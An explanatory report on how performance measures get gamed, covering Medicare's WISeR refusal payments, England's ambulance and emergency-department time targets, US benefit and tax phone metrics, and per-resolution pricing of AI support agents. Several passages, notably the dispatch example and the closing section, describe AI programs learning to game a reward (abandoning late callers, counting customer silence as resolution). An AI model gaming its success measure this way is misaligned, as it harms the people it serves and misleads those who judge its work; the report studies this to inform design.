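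CMS had real waste to cut. According to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, Medicare's spending on skin substitutes grew from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mostly because the average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Refusing requests doesn't lower prices, but a separate national price cap that started on the same day as WISeR should reduce this spending by nearly 90%. As a result, WISeR mostly reviews other services, especially treatments for back and joint pain.

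CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* gives the payment for refusing an advance request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- **Regional benchmark:** Medicare's average spending on visits that included the service, in that state over the previous 12 months, at current prices and without the patient's share.
- **Discount:** the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors in the state refused as medically unnecessary in 2025.
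- **Quality multiplier:** 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

If the benchmark were $2,000 and the discount 10%, $1,800 would remain, and the company's quarter of that would be $450. With the worst possible quality score, it would still receive $405. When a company refuses a bill for treatment already given, CMS uses the amount of the bill instead of the benchmark.

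The discount is a serious attempt to pay for impact, since it is meant to avoid paying for refusals that would have happened anyway. But it measures only the impact on spending, and only roughly. CMS credits the company with the whole cost of the visit even if Medicare then pays for another treatment for the patient. It also pays the same for refusing a useless injection as for refusing one that would have let the patient walk again, as long as the refusal stands.

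### The hospitals' objection

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told CMS before the launch that the scheme created "a perverse incentive to deny care that otherwise may be appropriate". It accepted that audits would catch outrageous refusals but expected them to miss the marginal ones, where a doctor's judgement matters most. It asked CMS to pay the companies a flat fee instead of a share of the savings. The AHA understood that share to be 10–20%, so the 25% in the guide strengthens its objection. At KFF's 2024 average of $17,200 for a nerve stimulator service, a 25% share would be $4,300 before the discount. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2025) urged CMS to drop the scheme.

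Hospitals earn money from the treatments in question, so they are not neutral. The flat fee has precedent, though. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. But this gives contractors little reason to look hard for waste, and GAO notes that they examine only a small percentage of claims before payment. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition, flat pay works here if the reviewer will do a decent job without a bonus.

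CMS replies to the objection in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, which lists the safeguards. They vary a good deal in strength.

**Clinician review.** A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. In HFMA's *Humata Health prepares providers for Medicare’s WISeR model launch* (2025), Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, says his software "can't say 'no'" and can only approve a request or pass it to a doctor or nurse. This protects patients from a purely automatic refusal, but it doesn't remove the incentive to refuse, because the clinicians work, directly or through a subcontractor, for the company that collects the payment. The AHA asked CMS to record how long the clinicians spend on each case and how often they overrule the software, which would at least show whether they were confirming its results without proper review.

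A company earns at most one payment for a given patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of every extra review. CMS argues that this rewards getting the first decision right, and it does make disputed refusals less profitable. But a refusal that the doctor never disputes costs the company nothing extra, so the rule offers the least protection to patients whose doctors give up. Under the guide, a request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new and can earn another payment.

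If a resubmission within those 120 days succeeds, the company earns nothing for its original refusal. CMS also takes the payment back if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. But nobody can appeal the refusal of an advance request until the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has rejected the bill. If the patient goes untreated, there is no bill and so no appeal, and the company keeps its payment.

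**Quality scores and audits.** A company that falls from the top quality band to the bottom one loses 10% of its pay. It could recover the loss by making about 11% more refusals of the same average value (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), so the quality multiplier is a weak deterrent. The threat of an audit is a stronger one, because CMS can withhold all payments or expel the company.

The arrow model from the previous section helps to show which of these matters most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that refusing a useless treatment is worth 1 and refusing a needed one does 2 units of damage. Paying equally for both gives f·g = 1 − 2 = −1, so any bonus for refusals makes things worse. Now suppose doctors get a share q of the wrong refusals reversed, and that reversal undoes both the damage and the payment. Then:

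f·g = 1 − 2(1 − q)²

This becomes positive once q passes about 29%. Under these assumptions, the scheme depends on how often doctors appeal bad refusals and win, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. Delay makes the condition harder to meet, since a successful appeal doesn't undo the weeks a patient spent in pain.

### WISeR's first months

The best evidence so far is a study that researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Brown published in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a national database of health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that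 CMS had planned to include but postponed did not fall, which is good evidence that WISeR caused the drop.

The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. The researchers suggest that the companies were fixing early problems, that doctors were learning what the reviewers wanted, or both. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Michael Barnett, a co-author and physician, wonders whether the extra paperwork will be worth "relatively little change in who gets care". His colleague Hannah Neprash points out that they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A 15% fall is therefore consistent with either great success or serious harm in the outcome WISeR exists to improve.

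Refusal rates don't settle the question either. Friese told Think Global Health, an online magazine, that Humata approves 88% of Oklahoma's requests immediately. According to a lawsuit described in the same article, the approval rate in Texas was only 62% at first and 84% after human review. For comparison, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers in three other markets refused at least one in eight standard requests during 2025. A higher refusal rate in Texas would be unsurprising even if the reviewer were honest, because CMS chose doubtful services for WISeR.

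The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that brought that lawsuit, has since obtained about 1,000 pages of CMS records. It found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" and warned three of the other five companies about backlogs, missing letters and a portal that didn't work.

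Much of this looks like the result of a rushed launch rather than an effort to refuse more requests. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, earns money only by refusing requests, yet before the start date it told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Slow answers still hurt patients. EFF found one request that had waited 83 days, against a target of three, and Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two. Delays can also look like savings in the early data, since an injection moved from March to May appears as a fall in the first quarter.

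Congress has left the model running for now. In July 2026, the Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah, by contrast, has let AI systems issue prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone. At launch the company charged patients $4 per renewal, so it too earns money for each act, though the state excluded opioids and other commonly abused drugs from the pilot.

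In a second pilot, which began in October, an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review that month, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which limits the damage from a bad choice.

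These checks on decisions are a form of process supervision. They should catch a wrong drug or a missed warning sign, but not a prescription that looks sensible to a reviewer and does nothing for the patient. For the renewals, Utah said it would also assess safety outcomes and whether people keep taking their medicine, along with satisfaction, speed and cost. That is closer to measuring health, although taking a blood pressure pill is not the same as having lower blood pressure. Neither pilot bases the company's pay on patients' health, whereas Medicare's ACCESS model does so for some technology firms.

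None of the acne pilot's staged reviews involves checking whether the acne cleared. Finding out would be cheap. Patients could send a photograph before treatment and again twelve weeks later, and a dermatologist could grade the pictures without knowing which came first. Acne often improves without treatment, so Utah would also need photographs, for comparison, from similar patients who had seen a doctor or bought a cream from a pharmacy.

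## Time limits for ambulances and emergency departments

Governments tend to judge ambulance services and emergency departments by speed rather than volume. Speed is closer to what patients need than the number of ambulances sent, but the usual target is a time limit, which each response either meets or misses.

### How a time limit changes the reward

Speed matters most obviously in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping and the patient soon dies without treatment. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, reproduce a formula that De Maio and colleagues derived from patients in Ontario, Canada. It gives the chance of leaving hospital alive:

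s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.679 + 0.262t))

Here t is the ambulance's response time in minutes. The formula averages over other factors, such as the patient's age and whether a bystander attempted resuscitation. Survival is 34% for an instant response, 19% at three minutes, 7.5% at seven, 5.9% at eight and 4.6% at nine. Most of the loss comes early, and there is no sudden drop at eight minutes.

An eight-minute limit replaces this curve with a step. A response scores 1 up to eight minutes and 0 afterwards, so the score gives no incentive to hurry once eight minutes have passed. A crew more than doubles the patient's chance of survival by arriving in three minutes instead of seven, but its score stays the same. Arriving at 8:00 instead of 8:01 raises the score from 0 to 1, although it saves only about 2 more patients in 10,000.

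A time limit often comes with a second threshold, the share of cases that must meet it. England's target was to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, so a service that had reached 75% gained little by doing better. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare this to Soviet production targets, which pushed weak factories to improve but let strong ones slip back towards the target. In 2000–01 the English ambulance services' results ranged from 42% to 87%. By 2009–10 the range had narrowed to between 70.8% and 78.3%, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011). Some of that narrowing would have happened anyway, because mergers had left fewer services, and averages over larger areas vary less.

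### England's eight-minute target

National Health Service (NHS) ambulance services in England were supposed to reach the 75% target by March 2001, but few did. From 2002 the government included the target in its annual "star ratings" of each service. A service that scored below 65% got zero stars, and its chief executive could expect bad publicity and might lose their job.

Some services then began to alter their records. If staff record response times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from the seventh minute to the ninth. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, show that in some services the number jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. Government inspectors used the counts between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many responses should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the suspicious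 cases, the actual number was outside the range that chance would explain. The inspectors concluded that about a third of services had "corrected" times by hand. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because its staff had been rounding the times.

The definitions could also be gamed. Ambulance services decided for themselves which calls were potentially life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

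Ambulance services could send a vehicle just to stop the clock without falsifying any records. The clock stopped when the first responder arrived, even if that was a paramedic on a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. According to NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from its medical director to the health secretary, this happened with a quarter of the patients who needed to go to hospital. A paramedic on a motorbike can do little for a stroke patient, who needs treatment at a specialist centre. An audit of the records wouldn't catch the problem, because the recorded time would be accurate.

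Dispatchers also had only 60 seconds to decide what to send before the clock started, so they often sent a vehicle before they knew what was wrong with the patient. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) describes three or even four vehicles going to one call to be sure of meeting the limit. Dispatchers recalled one vehicle in four before it arrived. While those vehicles were on the road they couldn't go to anyone else, so trying to meet the limit made some patients wait longer.

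### What the target achieved

Even so, ambulance services in England did improve. The number meeting the target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while Bevan and Hamblin put the real gains at up to 20%. London's result rose from 40% to 75% under a plan for improving the service.

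The other UK countries adopted the same target without the star ratings. Wales missed it, and its government lowered the target to 65% and then 60%. Scotland was also below 60% in the mid-2000s, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. In terms of Baker's model, all four countries used the same measure, but England attached a much larger bonus to it. England's ambulances responded faster and, as far as anyone checked, there was more gaming there.

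The gains hardly extended to less urgent calls. English services had no eight-minute target for these calls, and the share they reached within that time hardly changed. The limit for these calls was 14 or 19 minutes and carried less weight in the ratings. The number of services meeting it fell from 18 to 7 between 2001–02 and 2004–05.

It is harder to say how many lives the extra speed saved. The government had predicted up to 1,800 a year. The supporting research came from Scotland, where 6% of cardiac arrest patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived. Researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. But the data came from the years before the target, when nobody had a reason to manipulate the recorded times. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also counting how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times fell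 and that number didn't rise, there would be reason to check how the times had fallen.

### The 2017 redesign

NHS England tested its reforms in stages, and the best evidence is for the simplest one, which gave dispatchers more time to find out what was wrong before the clock started. The exceptions were calls that sounded like a cardiac arrest or similar emergency, which dispatchers identified with a few quick questions. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, compared pilot services with others before and after the change. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, and the few that got worse concerned lower-priority calls. With the extra time, dispatchers sent fewer ambulances unnecessarily, so ambulances reached serious cases sooner. The researchers estimated that the change could free more than 10,000 vehicle responses a week across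 England.

The next stage replaced the targets themselves. Previously, half of all calls had an eight-minute limit and the other half had no national standard. These are the standards that replaced them:

| Category | Share of calls | Standard | What stops the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 8% | Average of 7 minutes; 90% within 15 | The first responder sent |
| 2 | 48% | Average of 18 minutes; 90% within 40 | The vehicle that takes the patient to hospital, if one does |
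| 3 | 34% | 90% within 120 minutes | As for category 2 |
| 4 (least urgent) | 10% | 90% within 180 minutes | The vehicle that takes the patient to hospital, if one does |

An average has no cutoff, so every second counts equally, whether the ambulance arrives after three minutes or thirty. The new clock rule is at least as important, because a motorbike no longer stops the clock for a category 2 patient who needs transport. A motorbike still stops it for category 1, which is reasonable for a cardiac arrest, and a separate standard covers how soon those patients get an ambulance.

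There is much less evidence for the new categories than for the extra dispatch time. Three services tried them without a comparison group, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they could not call the new model "better" or "worse", only different. Response times stayed fairly stable in those services but worsened elsewhere. In its letter, NHS England nevertheless described the evidence for the whole package as "comprehensive and compelling". Its estimate of up to 250 extra lives saved a year was extrapolated from London and based on the quick questions for spotting cardiac arrests, not on the new time standards.

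The letter also promised to refocus the service on outcomes. Its new clinical indicators were the share of serious heart attack patients who get treatment within 150 minutes of the emergency call, and the share of stroke patients who get a scan or clot-dissolving drugs within 180 minutes. These are much closer to what saves the patient than a motorbike's arrival is, but they are still time limits on a service.

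### The four-hour target

Since 2004, English emergency departments have had a four-hour limit, counted from arrival, to admit, discharge or transfer patients. The government first required them to meet it for 98% of patients, then lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010.

Hospitals also found ways around the four-hour target. Bevan and Hood collected reports of hospitals drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring waits. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Those ambulances couldn't answer other calls, so hospitals met their own target by making it harder for the ambulance service to meet its target. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey remembered being dealt with that quickly.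 That is a large gap, even allowing for patients' unreliable memories of waiting.

The best evidence on patients' health is surprisingly favourable to the four-hour target. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a large spike in departures just before four hours. Because there were no good records from before the target and it applied to every English hospital, they estimated what would have happened without it from the shape of the data.

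The researchers first counted visits by length of stay and fitted a smooth curve to the counts for stays that the limit was unlikely to affect, those under 180 minutes or over 400 minutes. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each time in between without the limit. They did the same for death rates. Patients who left before four hours because of the limit, instead of after, would have a different risk of dying, so the researchers adjusted for the change in the mix of patients. Any remaining gap between the actual and expected death rates is the estimated effect of the limit.

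By this method, the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. The reduction at one year is only 3%, mainly because many more patients die over a year from all causes, and the number of lives saved is only slightly smaller. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. Many of the extra patients admitted received little treatment and seem to have been admitted to meet the time limit. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

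The team estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records, which suggests that hospitals didn't simply write down the wrong times. A more serious worry is that doctors may have hurried through patients who were healthier than their records suggested, in which case the method would wrongly attribute their survival to the target. The team compared the patients who were moved up with the rest on characteristics such as age, and found little difference. This makes the problem less likely, but the check can't cover anything the records leave out. The number of deaths avoided also varied with how ill patients were and not with how crowded the wards were, which suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths.

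Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, had already examined all 155 hospital trusts, the NHS bodies that run hospitals. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the distortions that critics had predicted. Gruber and colleagues did find distorted admissions in later data, so it is too strong to say in general that the target caused no distortion. More importantly, both studies found that the target made emergency care faster without obvious harm to patients' health.

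Later research gives some support for a four-hour limit. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED* reports on a study of more than 5 million English patients, which found that the risk of death rises for those who wait more than five hours for admission, with one extra death for every 82 patients delayed by six to eight hours. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used such evidence to argue against NHS England's plan to abolish the target. Long waits also happen when hospitals are overwhelmed in other ways, so the delay itself may not cause all of the extra deaths. In Australia, a study of 16 hospitals under a similar rule found less overcrowding but was inconclusive about deaths, according to Open Forum.

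A time limit does the least damage when it is close to the point where delay starts to matter. The four-hour limit for emergency departments is set shortly before the risk to patients starts to rise, so shortening a longer wait to under four hours avoids a real danger. In a cardiac arrest, however, most of the chance of survival is gone before the eight-minute limit for ambulances.

### What a dispatch program should maximise

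Planners use software to decide where to station ambulances and which one to send. The traditional objective is coverage, the share of calls that an ambulance can reach within a time limit. Erkut and colleagues proposed maximising the expected number of survivors instead, using a curve like the Ontario one.

Suppose a city's planners have three options for cardiac arrests and an eight-minute limit:

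| Plan | Response times | Coverage | Average time | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone in 7.5 minutes | 100% | 7.5 minutes | 6.6% |
| B | Half in 3 minutes, half in 9 | 50% | 6 minutes | 11.7% |
| C | Everyone in 5.9 minutes | 100% | 5.9 minutes | 9.8% |

For plan B, s(3) is 18.8% and s(9) is 4.6%, which average to 11.7%. Out of 1,000 patients, about 66 would survive under plan A and about 117 under plan B, yet a program that maximises coverage would choose A. Coverage and survival are therefore a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

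Plan C shows that average time can be a misleading measure too. It beats Plan B on both average time and coverage, but saves about 19 fewer people per 1,000. An average gives every minute the same weight, but on the Ontario curve, saving a minute raises survival by about 4 percentage points at three minutes and about 1 point at nine.

Some people who understand the table would still choose C, because under plan B the patients nine minutes away have less than half the chance of survival that C would give them. Critics accused English services of moving ambulances from the countryside into towns to meet the eight-minute target. A program that maximised survival could easily do the same, since an ambulance can reach more people quickly in a town. A city that wants to protect remote callers has to include that in the objective, for example by setting a maximum response time for the slowest tenth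 of calls.

A program that learns to dispatch by trial and error could also learn to give up on callers it can no longer reach in time. Say one caller has been waiting 7 minutes, and the nearest free ambulance is 2 minutes away. A second caller then rings from 7.5 minutes away from that ambulance. The only other ambulance is 10 minutes from both callers. If the near ambulance goes to the first caller, the two callers wait 9 and 10 minutes, both too long to score. If it goes to the second caller, the program scores one success, but the first caller waits 17 minutes. The second choice earns more reward when the program is rewarded for coverage, although expected survivors fall from 0.081 to 0.072.

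How much the choice of objective matters in a real city depends on the model's other assumptions. Erkut and colleagues tested the objectives on data from Edmonton, with up to 16 ambulance stations. In the simplest version, which assumed fixed travel times and an ambulance always ready, maximising coverage lost up to 7.7% of the possible survivors, and minimising average time lost up to 23.5%. Once 13 stations covered the whole city, the coverage objective gave no reason to build a fourteenth, even though another station would still have saved lives.

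But the survival objective's advantage shrank to 0.9% on average when they made travel times uncertain, and in half of the cases both objectives did equally well. When they also allowed for ambulances being busy, neither was reliably better. With uncertain traffic, the chance of arriving within the limit falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. This is good news for planners who only have coverage software, provided that it models the uncertainty. But the limit is still a sharp cutoff for a dispatcher who can see that a particular call is already late.

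The Edmonton figures also treat every urgent call as a cardiac arrest, because good survival curves for other emergencies didn't exist. That is a big assumption, since a stroke patient's chances depend more on reaching the right hospital than on how soon the first paramedic arrives.

Replacing the limit with a survival curve also leaves the clock open to gaming. The formula predicts survival from the response time, on the assumption that whoever arrives can treat the patient. If a program can stop the clock by sending a motorbike without a defibrillator, it can raise predicted survival without raising actual survival. The designer still has to specify that only a responder equipped to treat the patient stops the clock.

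## Counting a contact as help: phone lines, bots and AI support agents

An English ambulance service could stop the clock on its response time by sending a motorbike, and a phone line can do the same by promising to ring back. Phone lines usually report an average or a percentage, so their results also depend on which calls they include. A manager can therefore improve the figure without answering anyone sooner, by widening what counts as service or leaving out calls that went badly.

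### The Social Security phone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits in the United States. Its national phone number received 93.5 million calls in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Its main published measure is the average speed of answer, the average time callers spend on hold before an employee picks up. Callers facing a wait of more than five minutes can hang up and have the agency call them back. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), a caller who accepts the first callback offer is counted in the average as having waited zero minutes.

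Most callers accept. Employees handled about 33.1 million calls, 9.3 million from people who held and 23.8 million by callback. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts the average wait at 59 minutes for the first group and 111 minutes for the second. With callbacks at zero, the overall average is:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

This is close to the 15.9 minutes that SSA reported. With the real waits for callbacks, it becomes:

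(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) / 33.1 ≈ 96 minutes

The auditors' own full-year figure for callbacks, 108.6 minutes, would make it about 95.

The larger number overstates the burden on callers, because waiting for a callback while cooking dinner is much easier than listening to hold music. If a minute spent waiting for a callback counts as a fraction w of a minute on hold, the average is 16.6 + 79.8w minutes, or about 37 minutes when w is a quarter. The average equals SSA's figure only if w is zero, which would mean that callers don't mind the delay at all.

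Counting callbacks as zero also lets the average fall while people wait longer. If a million of the callers who held had accepted callbacks instead, the average would have dropped by nearly two minutes, even though callbacks took almost twice as long as holding.

The auditors still concluded that performance had improved, after recalculating SSA's published figures and finding them accurate. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average wait on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. Because both waits fell, the improvement doesn't depend on how SSA counts callbacks.

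One reason was a new phone system. Another was that in July 2025 SSA began assigning about 1,000 local-office employees a day to answer the national number. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. These employees do no local-office work on the days they answer phones. SSA's managers told the auditors they hadn't seen any major problems in the offices, but the auditors didn't check this.

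Senator Elizabeth Warren, who requested the audit, told Nextgov that SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had "lied about call wait times". Bisignano took the audit as confirmation of the agency's progress. The published number was correct by SSA's definition but was a poor measure of how long callers waited. Nextgov notes that Bisignano and the agency used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably.

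In March 2025 SSA added 13 phone statistics to its website, including the average waits on hold and for callbacks. By July it had removed everything except the average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the calls handled by automation and the percentage answered within certain times. Bisignano told Congress that the wait times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. That concern is reasonable, but callers who know the likely wait can also choose a better time to ring.

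### Callers who got no help, and callers who got a bot

About 25 million calls to SSA ended without any service, and the waiting times don't include them. Some callers gave up, typically after 22 to 38 minutes depending on the month. Others heard a message telling them to call later because the lines were full. Some missed their callback, and some never got one because SSA cancels callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day.

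Leaving these calls out can make a bad month look better, because turning callers away shortens the queue for everyone else. In March 2025, 29.4% of callers got the busy message, and the average speed of answer improved from 26.1 minutes to 19.7. The busy messages may not be the main reason, since SSA also served more callers that month than in any other. But the average alone doesn't show how many people the agency turned away.

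SSA's other headline figure was that it served 68 million callers, 65% more than in the previous year. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000, partly through a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. That is an increase of about 31 million automated calls over the year, while the total number of callers served rose by only about 27 million. Employees must therefore have served roughly 4 million fewer callers than the year before, if SSA's older figures are right. (The auditors didn't check them, and they came from a different phone system.)

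It is hard to know how many of the automated calls helped. Callers who speak to an employee can take a survey afterwards, and 87% of those who answered said SSA had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who deal only with the automated system don't get the survey, though they can leave comments through the website. For part of the year, SSA also counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about two things was counted twice. It corrected this in April 2025.

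KFF Health News reported that John McGing, a former SSA employee, called to ask how his son could avoid overpayments that the government might later claw back. The bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person. If he had hung up after one of those answers, SSA could have counted him as a caller served. One bad call is weak evidence about the other 35 million, and a bot is adequate for ordering a replacement Medicare card. But the count of callers served doesn't measure how many of them got the help they called for.

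### The tax agency's "level of service"

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, leaves more than half of its calls out of its main phone measure, the "level of service". This is roughly the share of calls that employees answer among those the phone system routes to them. In the *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers from within the IRS, reports that the level of service on the agency's main lines was 60% in fiscal 2025, but only 26% of callers spoke to an employee. The measure excluded about 27 million calls that the IRS sent to voicebots, about 11 million from people who hung up before they reached a queue, and some others.

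These two percentages imply that only about 43 of every 100 calls were in the denominator (26/0.60 ≈ 43). Employees answered 26 of those 43 and missed the other 17. If the IRS had sent 10 of the 17 to a voicebot, the level of service would have been 26/33, or 79%, with employees answering the same number of calls.

Sending those callers to a bot might still be a good idea, since a bot that can look up a refund helps some people who would otherwise get no answer. But the level of service would rise to 79% even if the bot helped none of them. In the IRS's surveys, about half of taxpayers found its refund bot helpful, and only 40% found its bot for amended returns helpful.

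Trying to raise the level of service has also taken employees away from other work. The IRS aims for 85% during the filing season, when most people submit their tax returns. To answer that share of calls, it has to staff the phones for the busiest times, which leaves many employees with nothing to do in between. The same employees also handle letters and account corrections, but the IRS hasn't found a way to switch them smoothly between the two jobs.

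In the 2023 filing season, IRS employees spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for the phone to ring. They closed an average of 1.21 cases an hour when they worked on account adjustments, so the National Taxpayer Advocate estimates that they could have closed more than 1.5 million extra cases in that time. Taxpayers with open cases tend to call about them, which adds to the calls the IRS is struggling to answer.

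The estimate is a maximum, since a phone line needs some idle staff to answer promptly, and the Advocate accepts that the IRS can't eliminate all idle time. Still, victims of identity theft waited an average of 21 months in fiscal 2025 for the IRS to resolve their cases, and the Advocate has asked it to stop moving the employees who handle those cases onto the phones. The Advocate also wants the IRS to replace the level-of-service measure with several others, including whether the first call resolved the problem.

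### AI agents sold by the resolution

Companies that sell AI support agents have begun to charge for resolved problems, so they have had to define what counts as resolved. Support software traditionally cost a fixed fee for each employee who used it, which makes little sense when the software answers customers itself. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, announced its new prices by saying that AI should be "measured in outcomes, not output".

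OpenAI is also moving toward outcome-based pricing. In July 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate technology teams would focus more on such pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). By late August the company had started to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support conversations, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

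The intended outcome of a support conversation is that the customer's problem is solved. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) explains in *AI成果計價遇測量困境 業界籲建立明確標準* that only the customer knows whether it has been, and the customer has usually left by then. Vendors therefore rely on what they can see in the conversation, and all four vendors below can count a customer's silence as success.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | What counts | What happens if the customer comes back |
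|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help | Intercom cancels the charge if the customer asks for more help in the same conversation |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | The customer asks for nothing more for 72 hours, and a language model judges from the text that the AI solved the problem | The check comes after the 72 hours, so an earlier request for more help prevents the charge |
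| Salesforce (Help Agent) | $2.00 | At least two turns of messages, no explicitly negative final feedback, and either no handoff to a person or explicitly positive final feedback | The session ends after two hours of chat or ten minutes by phone |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | At least one reply that cites a source or performs an action, and no request for a person within 72 hours | Complaints after 72 hours don't change the result |

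The Zendesk price comes from the AWS marketplace, where Amazon lists other companies' software. The four prices aren't really comparable, because each buys something different. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research predicts haggling over the definitions, and the details give buyers a lot to negotiate.

Intercom charges when a frustrated customer just leaves, according to its help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, by Sher. It also charges in some cases where the customer has asked for a person. If the buyer has set the bot to collect information before a transfer and the customer gives up at that stage, the conversation still counts as resolved. This does not seem to be a resolution in any ordinary sense.

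Intercom's own staff have found the rules confusing. At an event, they told buyers that a reply from a human colleague after the bot's answer would cancel the charge. They later had to correct this in bosbeest's forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. The charge depends on whether the customer asked for more help.

When it launched Agentforce, Salesforce promised not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal definition, however, the charge is waived only if the customer says they are unhappy. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Salesforce's Prasad Raje about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". Salesforce charges the $2 if the customer has exchanged enough messages before going quiet.

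HubSpot's rule allows it to charge twice for the same problem. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a customer who replies to an email thread after more than 72 hours reopens the conversation, and HubSpot can then count a second resolution. HubSpot's explanation refers to separate issues that come up over time, but the rule as written would also cover a customer who came back because the first answer was wrong.

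Zendesk has the strictest billing rule of the four. Before May 2026, it could count certain automatic replies as resolutions if nobody responded within 72 hours. It no longer charges for those replies or for conversations that fail the language model's check. Zendesk calls the conversations that fail "contained" resolutions and the ones that pass "verified" resolutions.

On the same day, though, Zendesk loosened the success rate that it shows to buyers. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives both formulas:

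old rate = verified / all conversations

new rate = (verified + contained) / all conversations

Suppose an agent has 100 conversations, of which 40 are verified, 20 are contained, 30 go to a person and 10 are only small talk. Counting the contained conversations along with the verified ones raises its rate from 40% to 60%, though the agent does nothing differently. Zendesk warned buyers that their rates might rise, and it recalculated up to two years of past results to keep dashboard trends consistent. A manager who compares the dashboard with last year's printed report would still see a higher rate, even though the agent had not improved.

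### What each definition would teach an agent

None of these documents describes training an agent on the billing rule. But each vendor earns more when its resolution rate rises. An engineer who tries two sets of instructions and keeps the one with the higher rate is already optimising for that rate, and reinforcement learning would optimise for it much more thoroughly.

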